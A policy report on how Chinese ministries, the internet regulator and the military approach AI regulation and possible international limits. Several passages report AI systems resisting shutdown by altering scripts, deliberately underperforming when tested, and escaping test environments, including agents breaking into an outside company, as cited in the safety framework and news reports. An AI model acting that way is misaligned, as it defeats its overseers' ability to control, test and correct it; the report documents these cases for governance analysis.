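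The provisions on computing power are more relevant to frontier AI. The plan supports new AI chips and seeks breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers use for the largest training runs. It also calls for more efficient training methods. Under a cap measured purely in computing power, efficient developers would get more capable models from the same allowance, so a country with good engineers but few chips might do fairly well.

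China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The consultancy Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reports that the plan refers to AI far more often than to integrated circuits and gives computing power its own chapter. Kreab saw a shift away from measuring success mainly by self-sufficiency in chips and toward using AI throughout the economy. The plan still includes a pledge to use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies, according to Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*. The plan's AI research priorities include high-performance chips, new model designs and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Interpretability research can help developers find dangerous behaviour, but it can also help them build better products.

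The table sets possible international limits against these plans. The last column is an inference, since the plans do not discuss such limits.

| Possible international limit | What the Chinese plans provide for | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a country's total AI computing power | A larger national computing network | Direct, because the network could not grow past the cap |
| Cap on computing power in one training run | Breakthroughs in ultra-large computing clusters | Severe if the cap is low; slight if it is above what Chinese developers can use |
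| Restriction on AI agents | More than 90 per cent penetration of smart devices and agents by 2030 | Severe for a general restriction; slight for one covering only dangerous uses |
| Ban on openly releasing the most capable models | Support for open-source models and communities | Direct for the strongest models |
| Foreign inspection of data centres | A domestic platform to monitor and schedule computing power | Possible on technical grounds, but sensitive |

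The five-year plan provides for the monitoring platform and for common standards on how to pool, monitor and schedule computing resources, so that the national network can match supply with demand. A government that wanted to enforce a cap on training would need much of the same information about who was using large amounts of computing power. By building infrastructure for growth, Beijing may therefore acquire some of what it would need to verify a limit, though it is unclear whether it would show the records to foreigners.

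### The ethics review measures of 2026

A set of rules on AI ethics is the hardest test of the label "development first". The official Chinese text, from MIIT and nine other bodies, is dated 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that MIIT announced the measures on 3 April. They took effect on a trial basis on the date of issue. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from SESEC, a European project on standards in China, lists the NDRC, MOST and the CAC among the signatories.

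The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. They apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. The CAC's main controls concern services that companies offer to the public, but under these measures a laboratory may need approval for a system it never releases.

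Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, includes an unofficial translation of the rules, which set out the review process. For example, if a company is developing an AI system to run a chemical plant with little human involvement, the project's leader submits the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended uses to the company's ethics committee, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members attend the review meeting. They consider whether the system is fair and explainable, whether it keeps adequate logs, and whether users can control it and intervene in its operation. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

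This project would also need a second review, because the government's list of high-risk work includes highly autonomous decision-making where safety is at stake. The list also covers systems that can mobilise public opinion, and systems that join humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. For the second review, provincial authorities or central ministries convene an expert panel, which has another 30 days to respond. After approval, the committee checks high-risk projects at least every six months in most cases, and other projects at least once a year. It can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

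These are real constraints, but the measures leave developers a good deal of room. The organisation that wants to do the work usually conducts the first review itself, although it must protect its committee's independence. An organisation without a suitable committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review. The measures refer back to MOST's general ethics rules of 2023, which require AI organisations to set up a committee only if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

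Under a further exemption in Article 26, a project may not need an expert panel if it already falls under registration or approval rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided those rules also cover ethics. A company developing a large chatbot could well qualify. The measures have no threshold for computing power and no special category for frontier models. The question about human control is relevant to loss of control, but the committee has no set test or passing score for models.

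Penalties are also indirect. SESEC notes that the measures create none of their own. Article 32 refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. An offender can be punished, but the severity depends on whether the conduct also falls under one of those laws.

A week after the announcement, MIIT's science and technology department published an explanation under a headline about safeguarding "high-quality" industrial development. It described ethics review as a way to hold a safety bottom line and promote innovation. It presented the Article 26 exemption as relief for companies and promised to help smaller firms with reviews to lower their costs. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May the ministry began a pilot in provinces that host national zones for AI industry. So the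 officials in charge of the review see it partly as a service to the industry it covers.

"Development first" is still a fair description of the ministries' priorities, but it should not be taken to mean that they want no rules. They accept that a committee may stop a project, though they have not adopted a general limit on how capable a model may be.

The measures also reflect MOST's changed position. MOST led the drafting and release of the 2023 rules, with the approval of the party's science commission, according to the accompanying notice. MIIT now has the main responsibility for AI, while MOST oversees ethics supervision across all the sciences. MIIT may have won a contest for control, but the change also fits MOST's planned move toward strategy. The science and technology arm of the Central Military Commission co-issued the 2023 rules but not the 2026 measures, while the NDRC and the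 CAC signed only the 2026 measures. The military commission's absence does not prove that military AI is exempt, because the general rules still apply wherever the new measures have no provision.

### How the ethics rules relate to China's diplomacy

In August 2025, MIIT asked for public comments on draft measures that it linked to China's foreign policy. Their stated aim was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Geopolitechs and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025).

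The final measures mention neither document. They cite Chinese law, a 2022 party and government opinion on the ethics of science, and the 2023 rules. MIIT's later explanation adds a party meeting of July 2024 but also leaves out the international initiatives. The omission is weak evidence, because the draft's first article, which set out its legal basis, had not cited the initiatives either, so there may have been nothing to delete.

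The episode does show how officials can use an international text at home. The two initiatives do not require ethics committees, but MIIT could cite them to justify a rule it already had domestic reasons to write. A foreign government that wanted China to adopt a safety measure might find this useful, since language Beijing has already endorsed gives a ministry some political cover. But the resulting rule is Chinese law, which Beijing can change without consulting other governments.

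The final text supports exchanges with other countries and work on international standards for AI ethics, but it gives foreign reviewers no role.

### Published views on binding international rules

The AI+ plan comes closest to a joint position. It favors the United Nations, as the foreign ministry does, and proposes to "explore" a framework with broad international participation. It also calls for closer alignment of technical standards and a joint response to risks. It neither provides for binding international limits nor rules them out. Because the State Council issued the plan, it is better evidence of government policy than of what the NDRC would argue in private.

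Institutes connected to the ministries show some awareness of severe risks in their publications. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by a policy institute under MIIT, lists loss of control among five types of ethical risk, alongside discrimination, harm to individual rights, social harm and unclear responsibility. It recommends deeper international cooperation, better domestic law and a balance between ethics and industrial growth. The recommendation on cooperation is broad enough to cover either an incident hotline or a treaty.

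In *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* (2025), Ge Huilin and colleagues proposed combining legislation, technical coordination and global cooperation to govern AI. Three of them work at China's national science foundation, which funds basic research, but this is an academic article and its proposals do not commit the foundation or MOST.

Neither the AI+ plan nor the ethics measures contains a direct statement from the NDRC, MIIT or MOST for or against binding international rules. Their reluctance is an inference from their mandates. The NDRC has an obvious reason to resist a cap on computing power, because it is responsible for expanding it. MIIT has good reason to oppose broad limits on industrial AI, but its institutes could gain from common tests. The inference is weakest for MOST, because its advice to the party's leaders is rarely public and can include warnings as well as plans for catching up.

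## The internet regulator: binding rules at home

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has a clearer record than the planners because it has enforced rules on AI companies for three years. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it, file it with the regulator and label its output, and officials can later take the chatbot offline. China therefore already accepts binding rules on AI, as long as the Chinese state writes and enforces them.

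That proviso is mostly an inference from how the CAC works. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that the agency would stick to its domestic system and leave the planned organisation in Shanghai, now WAICO, to represent China abroad. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard, noted that China had not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic has advocated. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

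There is a good practical case for keeping the rules national. The CAC can revise a standard within a year when the technology changes, whereas treaty amendments often take much longer. It can also order a company to withdraw a product, which an agency with the IAEA's powers could not do.

### One chatbot's route to the public

A Chinese company that wants to release a general-purpose chatbot built on its own model is governed mainly by the provisional measures on generative AI from July 2023. The CAC softened the text of these measures after bargaining with other agencies. The company starts with a security assessment of its training data, its model and the model's answers, which it can do itself or pay a specialist to do.

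The tests follow *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 and which has since become a national standard. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The first group includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. No group specifically covers helping people build weapons or a model escaping its operators' control.

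The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit stops developers from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

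The company then files its results through the local cyberspace office. Digital Policy Alert says the procedure covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which in practice include most public chatbots. A firm that only connects its app to a model someone else has filed follows a simpler process and registers locally. In both cases, the live product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

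Although the law calls this a filing, it works much like a licence. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content. The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Two months later, Digital Policy Alert counted 796, along with 481 locally registered applications.

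Since September 2025 the company has also had to label AI-generated content. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, explains that the rules require a visible label on text, images, audio and video that might mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that carry the content must check for labels, and users must declare AI content when they post it.

Enforcement continues after launch, often through campaigns. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, officials took down more than 3,500 AI products and penalised or closed over 3,700 accounts, according to HSF Kramer. Their targets included unfiled models, poor management of training data and missing labels. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai's regulator summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, a companion app, in June 2025 because its characters had produced vulgar content. The founder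 of another service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated, according to Chambers. Enforcement intensified again in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes partly to the labelling rules.

If the Hangzhou chatbot acts as a companion, it faces more checks as it gains users. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes draft rules that required a new assessment both after major technical changes and when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Chambers lists the million-user assessment among the requirements companies now face.

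### What the company never has to file

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could therefore train a far more capable model, use it to write its own software and never file it with the regulator. The 2026 ethics review measures might apply to that model, but the chatbot tests would not.

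This is a serious gap for frontier risk, because a dangerous model can do damage without being on sale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese laboratory could run the same kind of evaluation without filing anything under the 2023 measures.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The chatbot tests mainly cover what a model tells people. The best guide to views in and around the CAC on more severe dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the CAC guided the project and that two bodies under it, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released the text. The acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities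 and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, so the framework reflects a fairly wide range of Chinese technical opinion.

The framework sorts nearly thirty risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as made-up answers or decisions nobody can explain. Application risks come from how people use it, for example to make deepfakes. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, from unemployment and energy use to, at the extreme, AI that humans can no longer control. The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures, but Sheehan and Singer consider it an open question how the party ranks the risks.

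The drafters worried that extremists could use AI systems to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They recommended that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of training data. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

The first version, from September 2024, already covered loss of control. It did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 text added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The proposed safeguards were to leave final decisions to humans at critical stages and to build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would help with a malfunctioning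 system that can still be switched off, but much less with one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, calls the framework a technical document of TC260. It is not law, so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule unless a standard or regulation contains the same requirement. Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and at the United Nations a week later China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. In their view, the framework lets China lead by example but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

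### The 2026 version

TC260 replaced the framework on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a less distant scenario. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real external systems. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that humans may not be able to predict or control the pace.

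The new version calls for research into shared principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks" and names WAICO as a platform for cooperation. It still makes innovation the first priority. It also lists export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI, so Chinese negotiators could present lifting American controls as a safety measure. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty.

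When reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers the next day, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun cited the framework as evidence that China takes safety seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He did not present this domestic work as something for foreigners to check.

### From framework to standards

TC260 quickly began turning the framework into standards. In January 2025, four months after the first version, it published a draft map of the standards needed to implement the framework. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale. Version 3.0 sets out five grades, according to OhmyNews.

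Progress has been greatest where the CAC already had rules to enforce. The national standards on labelling and training data predate version 2.0, so the newer work is on risk grading and agents.

| Subject | Recommendation in Framework 2.0 | Related standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Watermarks and tracing | A national labelling standard and several practical guides |
| Training data | Exclude sensitive weapons knowledge | National standards on training data and its annotation, with no mention of weapons in their titles |
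| Risk grading | Grade by intelligence, use and scale | Drafting began in September 2025 |
| Loss of control | Human final say, circuit breakers, one-click control | No dedicated standard on HSF Kramer's list; a mandatory standard on agent safety is in drafting |

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are now getting the most attention. According to The Standard, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy in May 2026 in which they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk fields such as health care will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Officials also plan a national platform that would give agents digital identities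 so they can be traced.

In June China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). These standards mostly help products work together, although an agent with a known identity is also easier to trace after an accident. The mandatory safety standard matters more for oversight. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

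### No general AI law, but a duty to report

China has no single AI law comparable to the European Union's AI Act. HSF Kramer reports that members of the National People's Congress proposed one in June 2025, with a system for classifying risks and clearer duties over the life of an AI system. This was a proposal from legislators, not a government bill, and Geopolitechs wrote later that year that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding laws. The annual framework lets the CAC keep shaping the field without a comprehensive AI law.

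The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure while strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no test or threshold for frontier models. The amendment's higher fines may matter more to companies. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* puts the new maximum for a company at 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million US dollars), for security failures with especially severe consequences. A fine that size would hurt a small firm but have little effect on Alibaba, for which losing permission to operate is the bigger threat.

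Companies must also report cybersecurity incidents. Under CAC measures issued in September 2025, most network operators that discover a fairly serious incident must tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, according to Mondaq's Chinese review. Critical infrastructure operators and central government bodies have separate rules. A TC260 guide from the same month divides generative AI incidents into four levels. It recommends that providers report at once if a fairly serious incident, such as a large data leak or a grave breach of core socialist values, happens five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or may harm society.

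These thresholds suit a chatbot that starts insulting the party or leaking its users' data better than they suit an escaped agent. If an agent in a Chinese laboratory broke into a company's network, that company would probably have to report the attack as a cybersecurity incident. If the agent got out of its test environment but engineers caught it before it did any damage, it is much less clear whether anyone would have to report it. Safety researchers would particularly want to hear about such near misses.

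### What an international system could use

Incident reporting is the easiest part to build on. The CAC already receives urgent reports through its provincial offices, so Beijing could meet an international notification duty by adding escaped AI agents to the list of reportable events and passing on the relevant reports. Persuading the government to share embarrassing information, particularly with a rival, would be harder.

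The filing system would also help, since the CAC knows which companies offer AI services to the public and which models they use. But it registers services rather than training runs. An international register of frontier models would need to include systems that companies keep for themselves, which the 2023 measures leave out.

Governments could reuse the method of the chatbot tests more than the content. They could agree on sample sizes and pass rates, and replace the political questions with questions about, for example, growing dangerous pathogens. They would not have to publish the questions. The CAC does not publish its own testers' questions, and any government would have reason to keep a weapons test secret, because developers could train a model to pass it and the questions might contain dangerous information. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good a test is, so each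 side might have to run its own questions on the other's models.

Foreigners can already do this with some Chinese models. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. In August 2026, according to Reuters, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. That test required no inspection agreement, but outsiders can use this method only on models whose weights companies choose to release.

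The political part of the regime would have to remain domestic, because few democracies would enforce a treaty that treated criticism of a government as a safety failure. In principle, a treaty could cover weapons and loss of control and leave speech to each country. The two kinds of control are harder to separate inside the CAC, because the same officials and testing bodies handle both.

The CAC is also not independent. It is the office of a party commission, so a foreign government could not safely assume that it would disclose a finding the party wanted to hide. Nuclear inspection partly addresses this problem by having the IAEA check governments' own accounts of their nuclear material against what its inspectors find. An AI agency could likewise start with the CAC's records if it had an independent way to check them, although China's secrecy and data laws would restrict the agency's access.

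### Capacity to comply or a taste for discretion

The regime is good evidence that Beijing can make large companies obey. In 2023 Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to Outlook India, even though ChatGPT had alarmed the leadership about falling behind. Several major products came out once the rules took effect in August. The episode suggests that China is sometimes willing to delay commercial releases for the sake of regulation, though the delay was short and the rules were mainly about content.

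The same record can also be read as showing how much the state values its freedom to choose, some of which a treaty would take away. The framework is voluntary until officials turn part of it into a standard, and officials choose the targets of enforcement campaigns. The commerce ministry provided an even clearer example on 16 October 2026, when it proposed new export controls that cover some AI technology and required exporters to register immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the ministry also reserved the right to require registration for further kinds of transfer.

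Both readings fit the evidence, because a state can enforce rules well and still dislike outside checks. China has a strong record of enforcing its rules on public chatbots but little record of enforcement on anything else. If Beijing agreed to a notification duty or a common safety test, it could start with offices and procedures it already has. A limit on training would require new ones even inside China, because the CAC's filing system applies only once a company wants to offer its model to the public.

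## The armed forces and security services

The CAC's filing system covers AI services for the public, not models that the army or intelligence agencies use internally. The military and the security services publish little about international rules, so most of the evidence comes from three groups. PLA officers and military researchers write about how AI will change war, foreign ministry diplomats negotiate on military AI at the United Nations, and scholars at think tanks attached to the civilian security services propose ways to manage AI risks with Washington. None of them can commit the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which would have to order the PLA to comply with any agreement.

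### What the PLA wants from AI

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Its main attraction is speed. Software could combine signals from satellites, drones and radars, pick out likely targets and suggest a response while human staff were still sorting the reports.

The PLA also has doubts about its own officers. For about a decade, Chinese military media have complained that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected, failings known as the "five incapables". Software that helps with those tasks has obvious appeal to an army that has not fought a major war since 1979.

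Purchasing records show that the military is acting on this interest. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. These included contracts for intelligence-analysis software, autonomous vehicles and electronic warfare tools. The sample contains only contracts that the military was willing to publish, so it probably leaves out the most sensitive work.

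The PLA also tracks civilian AI itself. In 2018 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up local teams to look for commercial breakthroughs, and Asia Society finds them active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. They appear to have kept working through the recent purges of the PLA. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who led the science and technology arm from 2016 to 2021, from its list of academicians. Through these teams, the military can get its assessments of frontier AI to the leadership without going through a civilian ministry.

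### Doubts in Chinese military writing

Chinese defence experts are less confident about AI than official slogans suggest. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). These experts expected AI to matter a great deal in future wars but doubted that China could soon make full use of it. They cited weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing, vulnerability to cyberattack and a shortage of good military data. Some also questioned whether commanders could trust the systems.

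These problems can lead to escalation. Software trained mostly on exercises might misclassify an American patrol as the start of an attack and recommend an immediate strike. A commander who cannot see how the software reached that conclusion would have to decide whether to trust it, perhaps within minutes. If the American side uses similar software, each system may classify the other side's precautions as preparations for war.

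Losing command of a weapon would also be a political problem for Beijing. The PLA is the party's army, and its officers work under political commissars whose job is to keep it loyal. A weapon that acts outside its orders undermines the party's control of force, even if it hits a legitimate target. This is an inference from how the PLA works, but it gives the leadership a reason to care about human control regardless of foreign pressure.

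The articles in Bresnick's sample had to be acceptable to editors in a controlled press, and an officer who lists technical obstacles may be seeking a larger budget. The articles are still good evidence that military experts recognise the dangers, but much weaker evidence of their views on treaties, because an author can distrust a system and still want China to perfect it before the Americans do.

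Civilian scholars outside the PLA openly support both rearmament and international rules. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argued that the American military's use of AI was spreading from conventional to nuclear weapons, which could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike in a crisis and start an arms race that was harder to monitor. They wanted China to greatly improve its own AI combat capability and also to promote global rules for military AI.

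### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. In April 2018 China said it wanted a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

China's definition determines how much such a ban would cover. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2022 working paper used them to describe "unacceptable" systems. The table's last column is an inference about what each criterion leaves out.

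| Criterion | What makes a weapon unacceptable | A weapon outside the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill | A drone that only jams radar |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task | A drone whose crew sets the search area and can intervene |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working recall command |
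| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets | A missile programmed to attack only tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed during a mission |

The papers present the five features as belonging to one class of weapon, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to meet the definition, and very few would. A swarm of drones that could search a valley, choose its own targets and kill people without human approval would still fall outside the definition if an officer could call it back. The 2022 paper describes acceptable systems as ones that may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war.

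No competent army would want a weapon that killed at random and that it could not stop, so the PLA would give up almost nothing under a ban on this class. In the definition's favour, a ban on only the worst systems might be easier to agree on, and the criterion on evolution anticipated the fear that AI could develop in ways its makers did not expect. But the most likely dangers come from weapons that mostly work as intended and sometimes choose the wrong target.

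Chinese diplomats have occasionally used broader language. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told other governments to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". Taken literally, his words would rule out the drone swarm that the five criteria permit. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

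China has since gone along with a wider definition. In September 2026 a CCW expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers systems able to identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The description excludes cases in which the people planning an attack choose the specific target and the time. A weapon can qualify without being unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. The group works by consensus, so China could have blocked the text.

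The group's report also lists safeguards. States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and operators' excessive trust in the machine. These measures are close to what Chinese military authors might want for their own forces, but the report only describes ways to comply with existing law, and each state applies them itself.

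### Votes and signatures

China has tended to support general principles and discussion in the broader efforts to regulate military AI, but it has held back when other governments wanted a treaty or more detailed commitments.

| Date | Text | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US-led political declaration on military AI | Did not join |
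| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for action" from the second summit, in Seoul | Did not endorse |
| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain | Voted in favour |
| February 2026 | Declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign |
| October 2026 | UN committee resolution urging talks on an autonomous weapons instrument | Abstained |

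In April 2025 China answered the December 2024 resolution's request for states' views on military AI with a paper on the opportunities and challenges for peace and security, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists among its AI documents. Sending the paper did not oblige China to limit anything. The summit documents were not binding either, so legal obligation alone cannot explain why China stopped endorsing them. The Seoul text was more specific than the one from The Hague, and Beijing may also have preferred the UN to meetings organised by American allies. The United States did not sign the declaration in A Coruña either.

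The October 2026 resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. 日本時事新聞 reports that the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it. China abstained, which allowed it to avoid opposing a treaty that most developing countries wanted without committing itself to negotiate one.

China had another chance to take sides at a CCW review conference in November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia weakened the text over several days. At about 2:00 on the final morning, delegates were still considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30.

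The conference instead told experts to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. Either Chinese diplomats were ready to accept stronger wording, or they had no need to object while others were objecting. China's position will become clearer only if Russia and the United States drop their objections. Even a binding protocol would probably leave compliance to each government, since the CCW has no inspectors.

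### The Lima and Shenzhen understandings

The presidents of China and the United States dealt with each other directly in the two leader-level understandings on military AI. Under the Lima understanding of November 2024, the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Asia Society cites the White House's account of the meeting, and MIRI describes Xi as having publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. These promises differ slightly, because an AI system could leave the final decision to a president and still control much of what happens before and after it.

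For example, software might report to a leader that enemy missiles are in the air, recommend a response and warn that only six minutes remain. A human would make the decision, as Lima requires, but would rely almost entirely on the software's output. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. In a commentary from the university's centre for international security (CISS), he argues that the two sides should instead find red lines both can accept. Lima set one such line but did not cover early warning, targeting or communications.

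The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, and his wording in a television interview varied in scope. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a truck as its target, but the other two might not, and Bessent did not define "major".

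On AI, China's account, as relayed in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), mentions only Xi's general call to keep it under human control. That could cover weapons, but it could equally refer to a chatbot or a civilian laboratory. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on the day of Bessent's interview, a remark that *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) presents alongside the brief Chinese record. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

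The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed to the military promise in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into something more specific. The PLA could easily accept even Bessent's broadest version under China's own definition of autonomous weapons, because an officer who launches a drone swarm and can recall it is a human who is "involved".

Neither understanding lists the systems it covers, requires an exchange of information about command procedures, or provides for inspectors to check compliance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after Shenzhen, neither government had explained how the understanding reached there would work. Both understandings are therefore political commitments, and the Shenzhen one is not clearly documented. Trump and Xi could put the military promise in writing at the G20 summit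 in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

### The police and the Ministry of State Security

The civilian security services treat AI mostly as a cybersecurity and intelligence issue. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Xi uses it in his speeches to cover national security as well as the proper working of the technology. When a Chinese document calls for AI *anquan*, a computer scientist may therefore think of unsafe model behavior, while an intelligence officer may think of foreign spying.

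The Ministry of Public Security has the more visible role. Its cybersecurity bureau runs a "graded protection" scheme, under which organisations classify their networks by how much harm a breach would do and apply stricter controls at higher grades. Asia Society reports that the ministry is paying more attention to vulnerabilities in AI and to risks that arise when companies deploy it. The ministry also co-signed the 2023 measures on generative AI, which gives it a formal role in the CAC's system. If an escaped AI agent attacked a hospital or a power company, the police would be among the first to investigate.

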